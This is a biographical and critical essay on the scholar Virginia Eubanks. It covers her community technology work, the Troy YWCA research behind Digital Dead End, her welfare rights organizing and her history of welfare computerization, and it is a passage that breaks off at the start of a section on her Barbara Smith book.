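# Virginia Eubanks: community technology work, academic career and books

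## Education, first community technology work and university posts

Virginia Eubanks is an American scholar and journalist who writes about how computer systems affect poor and working-class people. She is an associate professor of political science at the University at Albany, a campus of the State University of New York, and her website describes her as an investigative reporter, essayist and memoirist. Her best-known book, *Automating Inequality* (2018), examines software that public agencies in Indiana, Los Angeles and the Pittsburgh area used to deal with poor families and homeless people. *Digital Dead End* (2011) came out of research with women at the YWCA in Troy, a small city near Albany. Eubanks also co-edited a 2014 book on the Black feminist Barbara Smith. Farrar, Straus and Giroux published her memoir, *A Guide to Open Water Lifesaving*, in August 2026.

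She came to the subject through activism as much as through scholarship. In UVA Data Points' *A Conversation with Virginia Eubanks* (2023), a podcast interview recorded in 2019, she said that she had spent 15 years as a welfare rights organizer. She also said that her teachers and colleagues had always found her "very difficult to discipline", a pun on academic disciplines that fits her career. She earned three degrees in three subjects, then held posts in women's studies and political science.

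### California

Eubanks's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 1994 BA in American literary culture from the University of California, Santa Cruz. It was an independent major, which usually means that the student designs it. That same year she took a class with Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist and historian of science. Haraway's 1985 essay "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" used the cyborg, part organism and part machine, as an image of how far people had already merged with their technology.

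Eubanks described the class in *The Academic Feminist*, an interview for the feminist website Feministing. The reading was heavy, and the lectures left her puzzled and fascinated. When she finally went to see Haraway alone, she asked a question about cyborgs that she no longer remembers. As Eubanks paraphrases it, Haraway replied by asking why she was so attached to mechanical parts when everybody is already a cyborg, including people who have never seen a computer. Eubanks concluded that everyone deals with technology all the time, whether they live in a high-rise in Bangalore or a yurt in Alaska, and that most thinking about it is rather crude.

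This recollection comes from nearly two decades later, and retelling may have made it neater. If Haraway was right, a woman who owns no computer still lives with technology, and poverty researchers can learn something by asking her about it. But by her own account, Eubanks arrived in Troy a few years later still convinced that poor women's main problem with technology was having too little of it.

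That conviction came from practical work. Around the time of Haraway's class, Eubanks began working at KZSC, a community and college radio station in Santa Cruz. She also worked with several community technology centers in the San Francisco Bay Area, which are local, usually nonprofit places that offer computers, internet access and training to people who lack them. She names two, Plugged In in East Palo Alto and Artists' Television Access in San Francisco. She told Feministing that these jobs got her interested in technology and economic justice together. She said she came to see technology as both a tool for organizers and an issue to fight over in its own right, like fair labor or civil rights.

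Eubanks recalled in the UVA Data Points interview that from about 1995 she also earned a living writing HTML, the markup code for web pages, as a contractor for the technology publisher CNET and others. One job interviewer asked whether she used ordered (numbered) or unordered (bulleted) lists, which counted as a hard technical question at the time. Friends from the contract work would ask, half joking, whether she had made her first million yet. Meanwhile, public housing was disappearing in San Francisco and the city was growing visibly whiter. It troubled her that people in the industry talked of solving the world's social problems while ignoring what was happening outside their windows. She said that this led to a crisis of conscience and that she "fled".

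### The digital divide in US policy

Community technology centers were a practical response to the digital divide, a term Americans adopted in the second half of the 1990s for the gap between people with computers and internet access and those without. In her 2007 article *Trapped in the Digital Divide*, Eubanks gives a short history of the term and the federal money that followed it.

In 1995, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, began publishing reports on how access varied by place, race and income. Many writers credit the phrase "digital divide" to Lloyd Morrisett, then president of the Markle Foundation, in 1996, though Morrisett had doubts about its origin. The agency used the phrase in the subtitle of its 1998 report. That year, President Bill Clinton promised to work toward wiring every classroom by 2000 and every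 home by 2007. The 1999 report alarmed policymakers most because it found that gaps in computer and internet access by education, income and race had generally grown, when many people had expected the market to close them.

Federal spending peaked in 2001, at $65 million for the Community Technology Centers Program and $42.5 million for the Technology Opportunities Program. In 2002 the two programs received $32.5 million and $15.5 million. President George W. Bush then proposed ending both in his fiscal year 2003 budget. A Senate spending bill restored the money in July 2002, but the administration proposed ending both programs again in its next budget.

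Eubanks wrote this history as a supporter of the centers who believed the investment was beginning to produce results when the cuts came. Other writers welcomed the cuts. She cites Benjamin Compaine, who edited a 2001 collection on the subject, as a critic of the digital divide programs, and summarizes the argument that they redistributed wealth unfairly and interfered with a market that would spread computers anyway. She replied that she had little faith in the market to bring about economic and social equality, quickly or at all. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because Eubanks was also concerned about low wages, and falling prices can put a computer in most homes without doing much to raise them.

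Even people who sympathized with the programs had misgivings about the phrase "digital divide". Ron Eglash, an STS scholar who co-edited a 2004 book with a chapter by Eubanks, hosts the project description *Graduate Teaching Fellows in Community Situated Research* on his website. It describes the digital divide as a useful wake-up call that people too often took to imply a "one-way bridge", with technology and knowledge flowing only toward the poor. The project aimed to have them flow in both directions.

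### Rensselaer and the dissertation

Eubanks moved to Troy in 1997. She told UVA Data Points that she thought she had escaped the technology boom, but found that the region was launching an economic development plan called "Tech Valley" that year, with the same promises she had heard in San Francisco. She took two degrees at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, a private technological university in Troy: a master's in communication and rhetoric in 1999 and, five years later, a doctorate in science and technology studies.

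During these years she edited *Brillo*, a self-published cyberfeminist zine about the internet and computing. Spertus (1999), in *Gender in the Internet Age*, introduced an essay by Eubanks for the newsletter of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an association of technologists concerned with the public effects of their work. According to Spertus, the essay opens by claiming that the internet is "actively and aggressively hostile to women", then describes Eubanks's successes in challenging the assumptions that keep white women and people of color out. It appeared in 2000 as "Paradigms and Perversions: A Woman's Place in Cyberspace". Eubanks was already criticizing the character of the technology, a problem that more access would not have solved.

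Science and technology studies (STS) is the study of how science and technology shape society and are shaped by it. A dissertation about poor women and computers could also have been written in a department of economics or social policy, but the STS approach adds an interest in how a machine or system got its form and whose needs its designers had in mind. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, on whom Eubanks draws, argues that social values shape the design of technical systems as well as their use, so a technology could have developed in more than one direction.

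If Feenberg is right that designers build assumptions about people into technology, a welfare office's case-management software embodies a view of the people whose cases it manages. Those people may know things about the software that its designers do not, and a researcher has to learn these things from them. The dissertation was a study of this kind. If computers were neutral tools, the important facts about poor people and computers would be how many own one and how well they can use it, which a survey could find.

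Eubanks's dissertation was titled *Popular technology: Citizenship and inequality in the information economy* (Eubanks, 2004, ProQuest record). The National Science Foundation supported it with a dissertation improvement grant (number 0322535) for a project named "Popular Technology: Participatory Strategies for Nurturing Community-Relevant IT Expertise". Eubanks was also a research assistant at Rensselaer's Community Outreach Partnership Center. She did her dissertation fieldwork at the Troy YWCA, where she had begun working in 2001.

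"Popular technology" is Eubanks's own term for an approach that combines older traditions. One is popular education, a way of teaching associated with the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, in which learners analyze their own circumstances in order to change them. In the account Eubanks takes from Freire and the American educator Myles Horton, a facilitator starts by reflecting back to participants the contradictions that shape their lives, rather than by following a syllabus. A computer class on this model might begin with what students already know about computers from their jobs and teach spreadsheets later.

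Another is participatory action research, in which the people concerned help to set the questions and act on the results. Eubanks defines it briefly as doing research with people rather than on them. Its advocates defend it on practical as well as moral grounds. *Practical, Epistemological, and Ethical Challenges of Participatory Action Research* argues that conventional methods rarely include the community and often fail to bring lasting change, but acknowledges that the participatory approach carries high risks and ethical difficulties of its own. The label is also used loosely. Some projects that use it do little more than consult people whose answers will not affect the plan, so a reader has to ask in each case who chose the questions and who could have changed them. In Eubanks's case, the method did produce a result she had not wanted, and she credits it with giving her the chance to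 find out that she had framed both the problem and its solution wrongly.

The third element is participatory design, in which a system's future users help design it. *Making sense of imbrication* (Eubanks and Campbell, 2004), a paper for that year's Participatory Design Conference, described a model program that combined all three. Eubanks and Campbell argued that narrow "technology training" was a poor way to give more people a say over technology. They proposed instead a critical technological literacy that participants and facilitators would produce together.

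### Posts at the University at Albany

Eubanks went straight from her doctorate to a faculty job. The University at Albany's *New Faculty* (2004), dated September 10, lists her as an assistant professor of women's studies. She soon brought her dissertation into her teaching, with a new course in spring 2005 called "Popular Technology: Advocacy and Activism in an Age of IT" and another in fall 2006 on science, technology and social justice. From 2007 she directed a graduate certificate program on women and public policy. Between 2010 and 2015 she also ran the department's internships, which involved relationships with more than 70 community organizations.

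Eubanks's CV lists her as an associate professor for the whole period from September 2004. The university's own list shows that she started one rank lower, so the CV presumably gives the highest rank she reached in that department. American universities commonly grant tenure with promotion to associate professor, but no public source seems to give the date of either.

Eubanks probably received tenure between late 2008 and the end of 2012, though this is inferred from indirect evidence. University at Albany's *Newly Tenured Faculty Include Experts on Second-Generation Ethnic Youth and School Bullying* (2008) announced 21 newly tenured faculty in October 2008. Inside Higher Ed printed what appears to be the same list, which includes David Miller, a psychologist who joined Albany in the same intake as Eubanks, but not Eubanks herself. She held a sabbatical fellowship at SUNY's Rockefeller Institute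 of Government from January 2013, and universities usually reserve sabbaticals for people who already have tenure.

Eubanks was on academic leave from September 2015 to August 2018, when she held a fellowship at the think tank New America and wrote *Automating Inequality*. A biography from her 2016 writing fellowship, Carey Institute's *Virginia Eubanks*, still links her to women's, gender and sexuality studies, the department's name by then. She returned from leave to a different department, political science.

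The sources give different dates for the change. Eubanks dates the political science post from September 2018, but the University at Albany had already called her an associate professor of political science on February 27 of that year, in *New Book Examines How Automated Welfare Programs Fail the Country's Poorest Families* (2018). She probably transferred during the leave and counts from her return to teaching, since her first political science course, on public policy in theory and practice, ran that fall.

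Her later courses included qualitative methods, citizen participation, and class, poverty and politics. She also continued to work in STS, writing a chapter on social movements for the field's 2017 handbook with Campbell and two others, and serving on doctoral committees at Rensselaer. As of 2026 she remains an associate professor. Her current profile, University at Albany's *Virginia Eubanks*, also lists an affiliation with the English department, while her CV, whose latest entries date from about 2022, lists one with public administration and policy. The English affiliation fits her writing, which by then included memoir and personal essays as well as reporting.

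## The project with women at the Troy YWCA and Digital Dead End

The YWCA of Troy-Cohoes was a residence for about 90 women, whom Eubanks described in her 2007 article "Trapped in the Digital Divide" as "highly resourceful" and living in transitional circumstances. It had a resource center with public computers. Eubanks's dissertation, several articles and *Digital Dead End* came out of her work there. She gave the length of the research as five years in the 2007 article and as four in her CV.

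The project had a loose design. Eubanks helped run workshops and worked with a participatory design group called Women at the YWCA Making Social Movement (WYMSM). She began interviewing women there in the summer of 2003, after two years in the community, and continued into early 2004.

The Institute for Women's Policy Research, which co-sponsored a talk by Eubanks in Washington, reported that she and the women in the project set up a computer lab, which residents staffed and kept going. They also made a tool for giving feedback on local assistance agencies. Eubanks compared the tool to Angie's List, a website where customers review plumbers and other contractors.

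### What the women said they needed

Eubanks had expected the women to have few technical skills. According to the Institute, two-thirds of them already worked in what it called high-tech jobs, such as data entry or network administration. The jobs paid badly, came with few benefits and did not last. Women often accepted the low pay hoping to gain skills for a better position, but they rarely advanced.

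The Institute reported this fraction secondhand, without saying how many women it was based on, and data entry is high-tech work only in a broad sense. But a woman who types records into a database all day has plenty of contact with information technology, so she is unlikely to need more. Other women encountered computers mainly through the welfare office. Eubanks told Feministing that the women's dealings with technology were often "invasive, exploitative and limiting", and that she learned this because they generously described their daily encounters with it.

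She also asked them what they needed. The most popular answers were "more buses, less racism, and fairer employment", and access to computers ranked much lower.

This may help to explain why, as Eubanks noticed, women at the new computer lab repeatedly and enthusiastically signed up for classes, then did not come. People who run training programs often take this for reluctance or inability. Eubanks thought the women had heard that computers were the way to get ahead, but had mostly had bad experiences with them. Her reading is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that some women wanted to attend and couldn't, because they had no reliable bus or their boss would not let them change a shift.

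One workshop, "How Does the D@mn Thing Work?", engaged at least one woman who had stayed away from computers. It used a donated computer that no longer worked. The facilitators took off the cover, handed out screwdrivers and told the women to do whatever they liked, since the machine was going to the dumpster. As parts came out, the facilitators explained what each one did. At first the women removed cards and drives carefully and passed them around. They were worried about waste and wanted to be sure that nobody could still use the computer. Once they were sure, they tore apart bundles of wires, pried the covers off motors and broke the pieces into smaller pieces, with what Eubanks called "a palpable sense of glee".

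Eubanks thought the women were taking revenge on the institutions the computer represented. Meredith Vary, a participant, gave a more modest account in a later interview. She had never before seen Patti, another of the women, take part in anything involving computers, and thought the workshop had made the machine less frightening: "I can kick it and things come off." The two accounts are compatible, but an ordinary computer teacher would also hope to make computers less frightening.

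### Redrawing the digital divide

The drawing exercise grew out of an interview on July 29, 2003, with Ruth Delgado Gutzman, a member of WYMSM. Gutzman, who was Puerto Rican, was finishing a master's degree in education at Russell Sage College in Troy and hoped to become a high school counselor. She called her own experiences with technology "very, very positive", but she complained that companies designed computers and software for business people and professionals. She asked where the mothers, the homeless and the people struggling to stay afloat were. She said that women in "survival mode" had no time to think about the latest anything, and that scholars who concluded that women feared technology had missed this. She wanted women to design a "technology for people" that everybody could use.

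As she and Gutzman talked, Eubanks sketched the popular idea of the digital divide, with its "haves" and "have-nots". Gutzman admitted that she sometimes felt "like a dinosaur" because she had no laptop, but she thought the picture was wrong. In her view, better social and financial conditions would improve people's lives, and technology was "just a little part of it". She took the pen out of Eubanks's hand and redrew the divide in the margin of her research consent form.

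In Gutzman's version, people on both sides have skills and resources, which they trade through a network with a computer as a node between them. She thought that not everything could be free, because everybody needs a salary, but that people could pay less cash or pay in services. She also expected resistance from the "haves", who were used to being comfortable and did not recognize what the other side had to offer. She wanted policymakers to stop looking at "the hole" and look at "the net".

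Eubanks made the exercise part of many later interviews because it got people past stock answers such as "computers are the future". In at least four of those interviews, the woman talked while Eubanks drew.

In a January 2004 interview, Cathy Roylance renamed the "haves" and "have-nots" technology "hoarders" and "survivors", and also called them "the man" and "the rest of us". Her labels change the meaning of the picture, because "have" and "have-not" describe conditions that might be unconnected, whereas a hoarder keeps things from other people.

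Five days later, Cosandra Jennings developed that connection in more detail. She called the divide "a crack in the system". In her drawing, arrows for money and labor run from the "have-nots" to the "haves", where they support the development of technology, and words across the crack describe a "systemic payoff" in the disconnect. If Jennings was right, the gap lasts because people profit from it, and handing out computers would not change that. She still saw a use for computers. A solid line runs from the "have-nots'" knowledge of the system, through a computer, to the "haves", who could learn from it how the other side lives. A dotted line labeled "maybe" represents social networks formed by computer.

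The women proposed different remedies. Jenn Rose, like Gutzman, had some faith in networks. She drew technology as one of four things that could connect people, along with media, neutral space, and education and trust building. Amanda Demers wanted a grassroots movement. Jes Constantine renamed the problem the "People Divide" and wrote in capitals that technology would do nothing unless the people at either end could work together.

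The six women's drawings show that some poor and working-class women had a worked-out criticism of digital divide policy, but not how common it was among the 90 residents, let alone across the United States. Women who join a design group or sit for a long interview with an activist are likely to be more political than their neighbors, and Gutzman was in graduate school. In the later interviews, every woman was dissatisfied with the image of a bridge over a divide, but this means less because Eubanks was asking them to improve on a picture she had come to doubt herself. The interviews are better evidence that earlier research had left out the question of whether computers harm people. A survey that covers only computer ownership will not find such harm, but a later survey could include the question.

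### The distributive paradigm

In the 2007 article, Eubanks used the work of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young to explain what the drawings had in common. Young's term "distributive paradigm" refers to treating justice only as the proper sharing out of benefits and burdens. Young held that supplying basic goods to people in severe need must come first, but she objected to the paradigm because power, rights and self-respect are not goods that can be shared out. They depend on how people treat one another within particular institutions, so asking only how much each person has leaves those institutions unexamined.

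Eubanks argued that this way of thinking had narrowed digital divide policy, which relied on demographic figures such as computer ownership by race and income. A program could equalize those figures without changing the labor market or the division of work between men and women, which she considered the deeper sources of inequality.

It also treated technology as a commodity that people own or lack. That leaves out the computers a woman encounters but doesn't own, such as those at the welfare office. Eubanks called such computers "technologies of citizenship" because people learn from these systems how the state regards them.

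Finally, it treated every complaint as one about access. Eubanks listed demands that were not about access, including openness about how social service and criminal justice agencies use data, freedom from excessive surveillance at work, and a chance to design software and hardware. She thought the narrow focus also weakened advocates politically, because those who had based their case mainly on a gap in ownership had little to say when the federal programs came under attack.

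Eubanks uses "critical ambivalence" to describe the attitude of women who hear the promises made for technology and experience its harms. This attitude explains how women in the same community could call a computer "a window", "the future" and "a lifesaver", and then enjoy smashing one. A 2003 report from the Pew Internet and American Life Project had named technological pessimism as a significant barrier to going online. Eubanks disagreed, because the women she knew kept trying to use computers. She saw their ambivalence as the start of an analysis that a teacher could build on.

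Eubanks took the word "ambivalence" from Andrew Feenberg but used it differently. Feenberg called technology itself ambivalent because its development is open, while Eubanks mostly applied the word to the women's feelings. The two uses are compatible if the women's mixed feelings were a response to possibilities that really were open, as she believed. The concept is hard to test, however, because Eubanks took women's persistence as evidence against pessimism and their staying away as evidence of ambivalence.

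Other researchers, whom Eubanks discussed in the article, had already gone well beyond counting computers. Lisa Servon wanted access to include resources, education and skills. Karen Mossberger and colleagues added divides in skills, economic opportunity and democracy to the divide in access. Andrew Clement and Leslie Regan Shade proposed an "access rainbow" of seven layers, including devices, software, literacy and governance. A supporter of this work could fairly say that Eubanks was criticizing a position the better scholars had abandoned. A broad idea of access covers the education and fairer jobs that the women in Troy wanted, and the rainbow's governance layer concerns who makes the decisions.

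Eubanks replied that even these models described people by what they lacked. *Toward People's Community Control of Technology*, a Social Science Research Council review of the field, supports part of her reply. It recounts how researchers broadened the term "digital divide" as more Americans went online, but continued to treat access to computing as both the problem and the solution.

The disagreement matters most in a case like the welfare office, where Eubanks had the better argument. A client might understand the agency's database perfectly and still be unable to keep her information out of it, and more access or training would not change that. On wages, schooling and job training, the two sides wanted much the same things, and Eubanks acknowledged that some items on her own list were distributive.

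### Popular technology

The YWCA project combined elements of the three traditions behind popular technology. The demolition workshop started from the women's own feelings about computers, as a popular educator would. The drawing exercise was participatory research because it let Gutzman correct the researcher's statement of the problem. WYMSM involved women in design as well as learning.

In their 2004 conference paper, Eubanks and Campbell described the program as both feminist and Freirean. Facilitators and participants co-produced a series of collective research projects, and Eubanks and Campbell then examined what these projects could add to participatory design. In a second 2007 article, in *Science and Public Policy*, Eubanks presented popular technology as a technique for addressing oppression and argued that it suited the inequalities of the information age better than strategies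 focused on distribution.

In his review of *Digital Dead End*, David Nemer noted that Eubanks treated technology as a possible but not necessary part of a popular technology program. The aim was "critical technological citizenship", meaning roughly that people can judge the systems around them and take part in decisions about them. This makes success hard to measure, because there is no obvious way to count better judgment as a training program can count certificates or jobs.

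### The argument of *Digital Dead End*

MIT Press published *Digital Dead End* in 2011, when politicians were again promising that broadband and high-tech jobs would lift the country out of a slump. Eubanks (2011) called such hopes "magical thinking". She argued that the information economy tended to amplify existing inequalities, and that poor women already lived surrounded by its technology. Separate chapters cover the regional economy, the welfare system and popular technology.

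The economic argument is that high-tech growth brings many bad jobs along with the good ones. *The High Tech Equity Agenda Part 1* (Eubanks, 2011), a post on her website soon after publication, gives figures for New York's Capital Region, which includes Troy. Between 2001 and 2008 the region lost nearly 5,000 jobs in manufacturing and construction. It gained 3,387 in finance and in professional and business services, her "top tier", and more than 12,300 in education, health, leisure, hospitality and other services. By her count, service industries provided 78% of the growth. Leisure and hospitality grew by 14.7% and paid an average of $262 a week in 2000 dollars.

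The figures show that Tech Valley did not make the region mainly a place of well-paid technical work. They are weaker evidence that high-tech development caused the growth in low-wage jobs, since hospitals and restaurants were also hiring in many places that had no such plan. The categories also group jobs by industry rather than by pay, so health services include surgeons and business services include office cleaners.

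The book ends with a nine-point "high-tech equity agenda". Eubanks called for protecting low-wage workers, ending tax breaks for high-tech companies, supporting people who do care work and raising the minimum wage. Other points concern democratic participation, more community technology centers, the rights of residents in areas undergoing rapid change, and electronic waste. The ninth is that everyone is "equally precious" in building a fairer information age. Although Eubanks criticized the distributive paradigm, her agenda included a good deal of redistribution. She also still supported expanding access through community technology centers, which she thought met real needs and could become places for political organizing.

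### Reviews and the question of power

Nemer's review was favorable throughout. He called the book accessible and recommended it to students, scholars and policymakers. Douglas Walls's (2011) review in *Community Literacy Journal*, also titled *Digital Dead End*, was more mixed. Walls welcomed the book's shift from portraying poor women as lacking technology to showing that technology is everywhere in their lives. He found the drawings particularly interesting. He also praised the discussion of surveillance, because writers on privacy seldom considered how people on public assistance experience surveillance.

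Walls's main complaint was that Eubanks rushed. He thought popular technology was a powerful idea, but that she had not taken the time to explain it as theory and was much more comfortable describing projects she had been part of. He found her "rushed claims about universality and experience" troubling. He thought she was at her best in the economics chapter when showing how unstable information-based economies are, but that the chapter's many pages of argument and tables lost the women's voices and moved too quickly between Troy and the world. He was also mildly irritated that she regretted a lack of scholarship on citizenship and technology when his own field, rhetoric and composition, had produced plenty.

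The complaint about universality seems fair, since so much of the book is based on one building. The complaint about theory applies more to popular technology than to the distributive paradigm, which Eubanks had worked out carefully in 2007.

Walls liked the appendices more. They run to almost fifty pages, explain how Eubanks gathered her data, and include sample documents and exercises. He thought teachers and community groups could use them directly. A group that has the exercises can also run them without a university researcher, which affects who controls participatory research. Nygreen (2009) warned that when a university scholar builds an academic research program on participatory action research, the method can reproduce the unequal power it is supposed to challenge. She proposed treating it as a set of principles for research rather than a method that an outsider initiates.

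This criticism could be made of Eubanks, who earned a doctorate from the project, held the grant and was the sole author of the 2007 article. In 2009 she addressed the problem of power in "Double-Bound: Putting the Power Back in Participatory Research", published in a special issue of the women's studies journal *Frontiers* on feminist approaches to knowledge, method and science.

Eubanks did share the credit and the proceeds in some ways. The 2007 article gives the women's full names and lists their interviews among the works cited, alongside texts by Young and Feenberg. The royalties from *Digital Dead End* went to two organizations she had helped found, the Popular Technology Workshops and the welfare rights group Our Knowledge, Our Power.

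## Welfare rights organizing, the Barbara Smith book and the New America years

In *Episode 177* of the inSocialWork podcast, an interview recorded in March 2015 for the University at Buffalo's School of Social Work, Eubanks recalled that after her first year at the YWCA, several women told her that her questions were "dumb" and had nothing to do with their lives. They told her that the places where they did deal with technology included the welfare office. Eubanks had not gone to Troy to work on welfare, but between 2005 and 2017 she made the welfare office her main subject, first as an organizer and then as a researcher and journalist.

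### Our Knowledge, Our Power

The welfare rights group Our Knowledge, Our Power: Surviving Welfare (OKOP) grew out of the conversations at the YWCA. Eubanks told Feministing in 2012 that the social service system had such a large and often harmful effect on her friends and neighbors that they had to build an organization to deal with it together. By then OKOP had more than fifty members in New York's Capital Region.

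The group apparently ran from 2005 to 2015. Eubanks's CV supports the starting date, listing a 2005–2006 grant and an October 2005 conference talk that use the group's name. The evidence for the end date is weaker. In March 2015 the podcast's host introduced Eubanks as one of the group's founders, but that doesn't show whether the group still met.

The first grant, $4,000 from the Holding Our Own Foundation, paid for "Saturday Schools", a joint project of the YWCA, a local independent media center and the Popular Technology Workshops.

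Eubanks and the women at the YWCA planned a video game called "Beat the System: Surviving Welfare" to teach people about welfare. About 100 people came to a workshop to play The Sims, a commercial game in which the player runs a simulated person's life. They then took part in a live simulation of poverty designed by a welfare rights organization, and compared the two. They asked who starts out in life with $10,000, and where a person gets a job and a car just shows up to take them to it. Nobody programmed the new game. Instead, the women researched common experiences in the welfare system, built characters from them and wrote exercises that asked people how they would respond. Eubanks called the project "middling successful" as technology design, but she thought the exercises were very useful.

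The other exercise used a "self-sufficiency calculator" from New York City. An organizer goes through a person's finances and checks which benefits they qualify for, and the program then calculates the hourly wage needed to pay for decent housing, education and health care. A mother of two might learn that she needed $45 an hour when the minimum wage was about $7. Eubanks said people concluded that their financial problems were really society's. The mother could not close that gap by budgeting more carefully, but the gap alone does not prove that society is at fault, because someone else might conclude that she needs a degree.

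OKOP based its politics on human rights. Its members held that everyone has a right to food, housing, good education, affordable health care, communication and a job that pays a living wage. This let them testify that the welfare rules themselves left people hungry, whereas a client appealing a denial usually has to show that the agency broke its rules. But American courts do not enforce most of the rights they claimed, so their testimony could work only by persuading people.

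The group set out to collect such testimony with the Poor People's Economic Human Rights Campaign, a national organization. A $3,000 grant for 2009 to 2011 supported a plan to record 100 accounts of abuses in the Capital Region and publish some of them in a booklet. Accounts gathered to document abuses can show what kinds of harm occur but not how often, though that was enough for organizing. In March 2013 the group received $1,500 from the Resist Foundation to take its evidence that October to the World Courts of Women on Poverty in the United States, public hearings with no legal force at which women testify about harm done to them. OKOP also planned to use the hearing to recruit and mobilize people at home.

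### The Popular Technology Workshops

The Popular Technology Workshops trained community organizations, nonprofits, students and social movements. Eubanks had noticed that most activists thought of technology only as a tool. The workshops taught that every issue a group works on is also a technology issue. Eubanks gave the example of a group that campaigns against police brutality, which has to take a position on body cameras, police drones and the use of statistics to decide where officers go, even if it never uses a computer to organize.

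Eubanks gave two accounts of how the workshops began. She told Feministing that they came out of conversations with other activists on her book tours and at her public lectures, which suggests a date around 2011. But in the podcast she said they came out of the YWCA project, and they already appear in the Saturday Schools grant in 2005. The book tours probably gave an existing local program a wider audience.

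### Technologies of citizenship

Eubanks published a book chapter in 2006 on technologies of citizenship, her term for systems that teach people how the state regards them. She described an example to inSocialWork. A woman goes to the welfare office about her case and sits opposite a caseworker, facing the back of a monitor. (Women in Troy told Eubanks that they saw "the butts of computers all day long".) The caseworker looks at the screen and tells the woman that she is not in the system. The woman cannot see what the record contains, whether someone has misspelled her name, or which programs the caseworker has checked.

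Even if the office broke no privacy rule and made no mistake, the woman learns that the state's record counts for more than her own account, and that officials are allowed to read her file but she is not. Eubanks suggested giving the client a second screen so that she and an official could fill in the form together. The client could then correct errors and ask about programs she had not heard of.

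People would have learned much the same lesson from a paper file in a locked cabinet, so the computer is only part of the cause. A second screen would not change the eligibility rules. Eubanks would probably agree, because she said that when people pressed her for a solution, she recommended giving poor people money without conditions.

### The National Science Foundation study

The National Science Foundation funded Eubanks from March 2007 to February 2011 to study these lessons systematically. The grant was for $104,927, according to its project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. Earlier writing on the ethics of welfare computers had mostly dealt with data security, confidentiality and privacy. Eubanks proposed to study power and autonomy, which prior research suggested mattered more to clients.

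She chose two technologies used in New York, CONNECTIONS and electronic benefit transfer (EBT). CONNECTIONS was a database meant to hold a single electronic file for each family involved with child protection, preventive services, foster care or adoption. EBT put food stamps and cash benefits on a plastic card that works much like a debit card. Over 24 months, she planned to hold 12 participatory workshops and 60 interviews with clients and front-line caseworkers. She wanted to know what position the technology put them in, what they learned from it about citizenship, and whether those lessons affected other parts of their lives.

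The study was supposed to produce a book called *Technologies of Citizenship: Welfare Administration, Devolution and Social Justice*, but Eubanks's CV lists no book by that title. It does list a 2011 conference paper on CONNECTIONS and the erosion of welfare rights, and a 2012 book chapter on technologies of citizenship.

Eubanks probably described some of the results in the podcast, where she discussed research with clients and caseworkers in Rensselaer County, which includes Troy. By her account, New York had bought CONNECTIONS from Texas, where it had not worked, and was by then on its nineteenth version. Caseworkers told her that it was much better than before, but she wondered what they were comparing it with, since some might never have worked without it. When she asked what they needed to do their jobs well, they said they wanted a full picture of the community's resources and troubles,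 time to talk to people one on one, and access to networks. CONNECTIONS did not let them use the internet to check whether a food pantry was still open.

These observations are about casework and don't show whether clients carry lessons from the computer into political life. That would have been hard to establish from the planned interviews, because a woman who has stopped voting after years on welfare may have learned that she doesn't count from the computer, the rules, the caseworker or the waiting room.

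### The Welfare Management System

During her sabbatical at the Rockefeller Institute in 2013, Eubanks went to the New York State archives to find out when the welfare office got its computers. She had assumed they arrived after the 1996 federal welfare reform, but the files showed that the state already had them in 1996. She worked backward until she reached the governorship of Nelson Rockefeller, which ended in 1973.

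In *poverty high tech billionaires*, a post on her website, Eubanks (2013) described this as research for a book to be called *The Digital Poorhouse: Computers, Public Services and American Citizenship*. Her subject that month was the Welfare Management System, which New York developed in the 1970s and 1980s and still used to manage case files and calculate eligibility for hundreds of thousands of families.

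She had come across a 1973 *Village Voice* article by Phil Tracy about H. Ross Perot, the computer magnate who later ran twice for president. The state wanted to computerize welfare and Medicaid, a job worth $30 million, and invited firms to compete for $40,000 contracts to propose a system. Nine firms applied and the state chose five, leaving out Perot's company, Electronic Data Systems. According to Tracy, Perot then met with Rockefeller and the state's social services commissioner. The state reconsidered the company, cut the number of contracts to three, and gave it one.

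Tracy also reported a charge that the company had cleared a backlog of some 150,000 medical claims in Iowa by switching off the computer's safeguards and approving everything. Eubanks compared this to Indiana, which had hired a group of companies led by IBM to automate its welfare applications and was now accusing IBM of clearing cases in bulk. She wrote that Perot's firm approved people indiscriminately, while IBM denied them. The comparison relies on accusations, since the charges against Perot's firm come from a newspaper article and those against IBM come from Indiana's lawsuit over a contract worth more than a billion dollars.

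By 2015 Eubanks had a political explanation for the timing of welfare's computerization. The welfare rights movement had won court cases that made it hard for states to turn people away openly, and the rolls were growing quickly. There was a backlash and a recession, and Rockefeller's reforms emphasized work and fraud in language she found surprisingly similar to that of the 1996 welfare reform. Computers moved decisions from local offices to the state and, in her view, created a new bottleneck that nobody had to defend in public. She did not think a small group had plotted this.

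In the podcast she dated the systems to the late 1960s and early 1970s, which seems too early for the Welfare Management System, since the state was still inviting proposals in 1973. A larger problem is that growing rolls would lead almost any state to buy computers, even a generous one. A historian would need to know what officials asked the designers to build, and whether the finished system turned away more eligible people than the clerks had, to tell the two motives apart.

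### Caseworkers and computers

Eubanks did not think the old caseworkers had been fair. In *caseworkers vs computers* (Eubanks, December 2013), she acknowledged that clients accused them of racial and class bias, and that an automated system could at best spare people the caseworkers' judgment and prying. She blamed the failures of automation on the American habit of making aid depend on whether a person deserves it, which she thought computers were unsuited to judge. She proposed ending means-testing, which limits aid to people who can prove they are poor. She argued that the Social Security Administration had automated its payments successfully because it counts credits and does not verify income or readiness to work.

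The contrast with Social Security is instructive, but a program without a means test also pays people who are not poor, so it either costs much more or gives each poor person less. Many people who agreed with Eubanks about Indiana would still want a means test, but a simpler one.

In the 2015 interview she defended human discretion with an analogy to criminal sentencing. Progressives worried about racist judges had joined law-and-order conservatives to support mandatory guidelines, which led to a huge increase in the imprisonment of young Black and brown people. She feared that software would likewise replace a caseworker's visible bias with hidden bias. But the guidelines did so much damage partly because they set long sentences, and lawmakers could have set short ones. Rules in software can also be easier to inspect than a caseworker's reasons, if the agency lets outsiders see them.

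### *Ain't Gonna Let Nobody Turn Me Around*

Eubanks interrupted the welfare research to edit a book with Barbara Smith, a project she later called a "detour". Smith is a writer and organizer who helped found the Combahee River Collective, a Black feminist group, and co-wrote its 1977 statement, which argued that racism, sexism and class oppression work together and cannot be fought one at a time. She also co-founded Kitchen Table: Women of Color Press and later served on Albany's Common Council.

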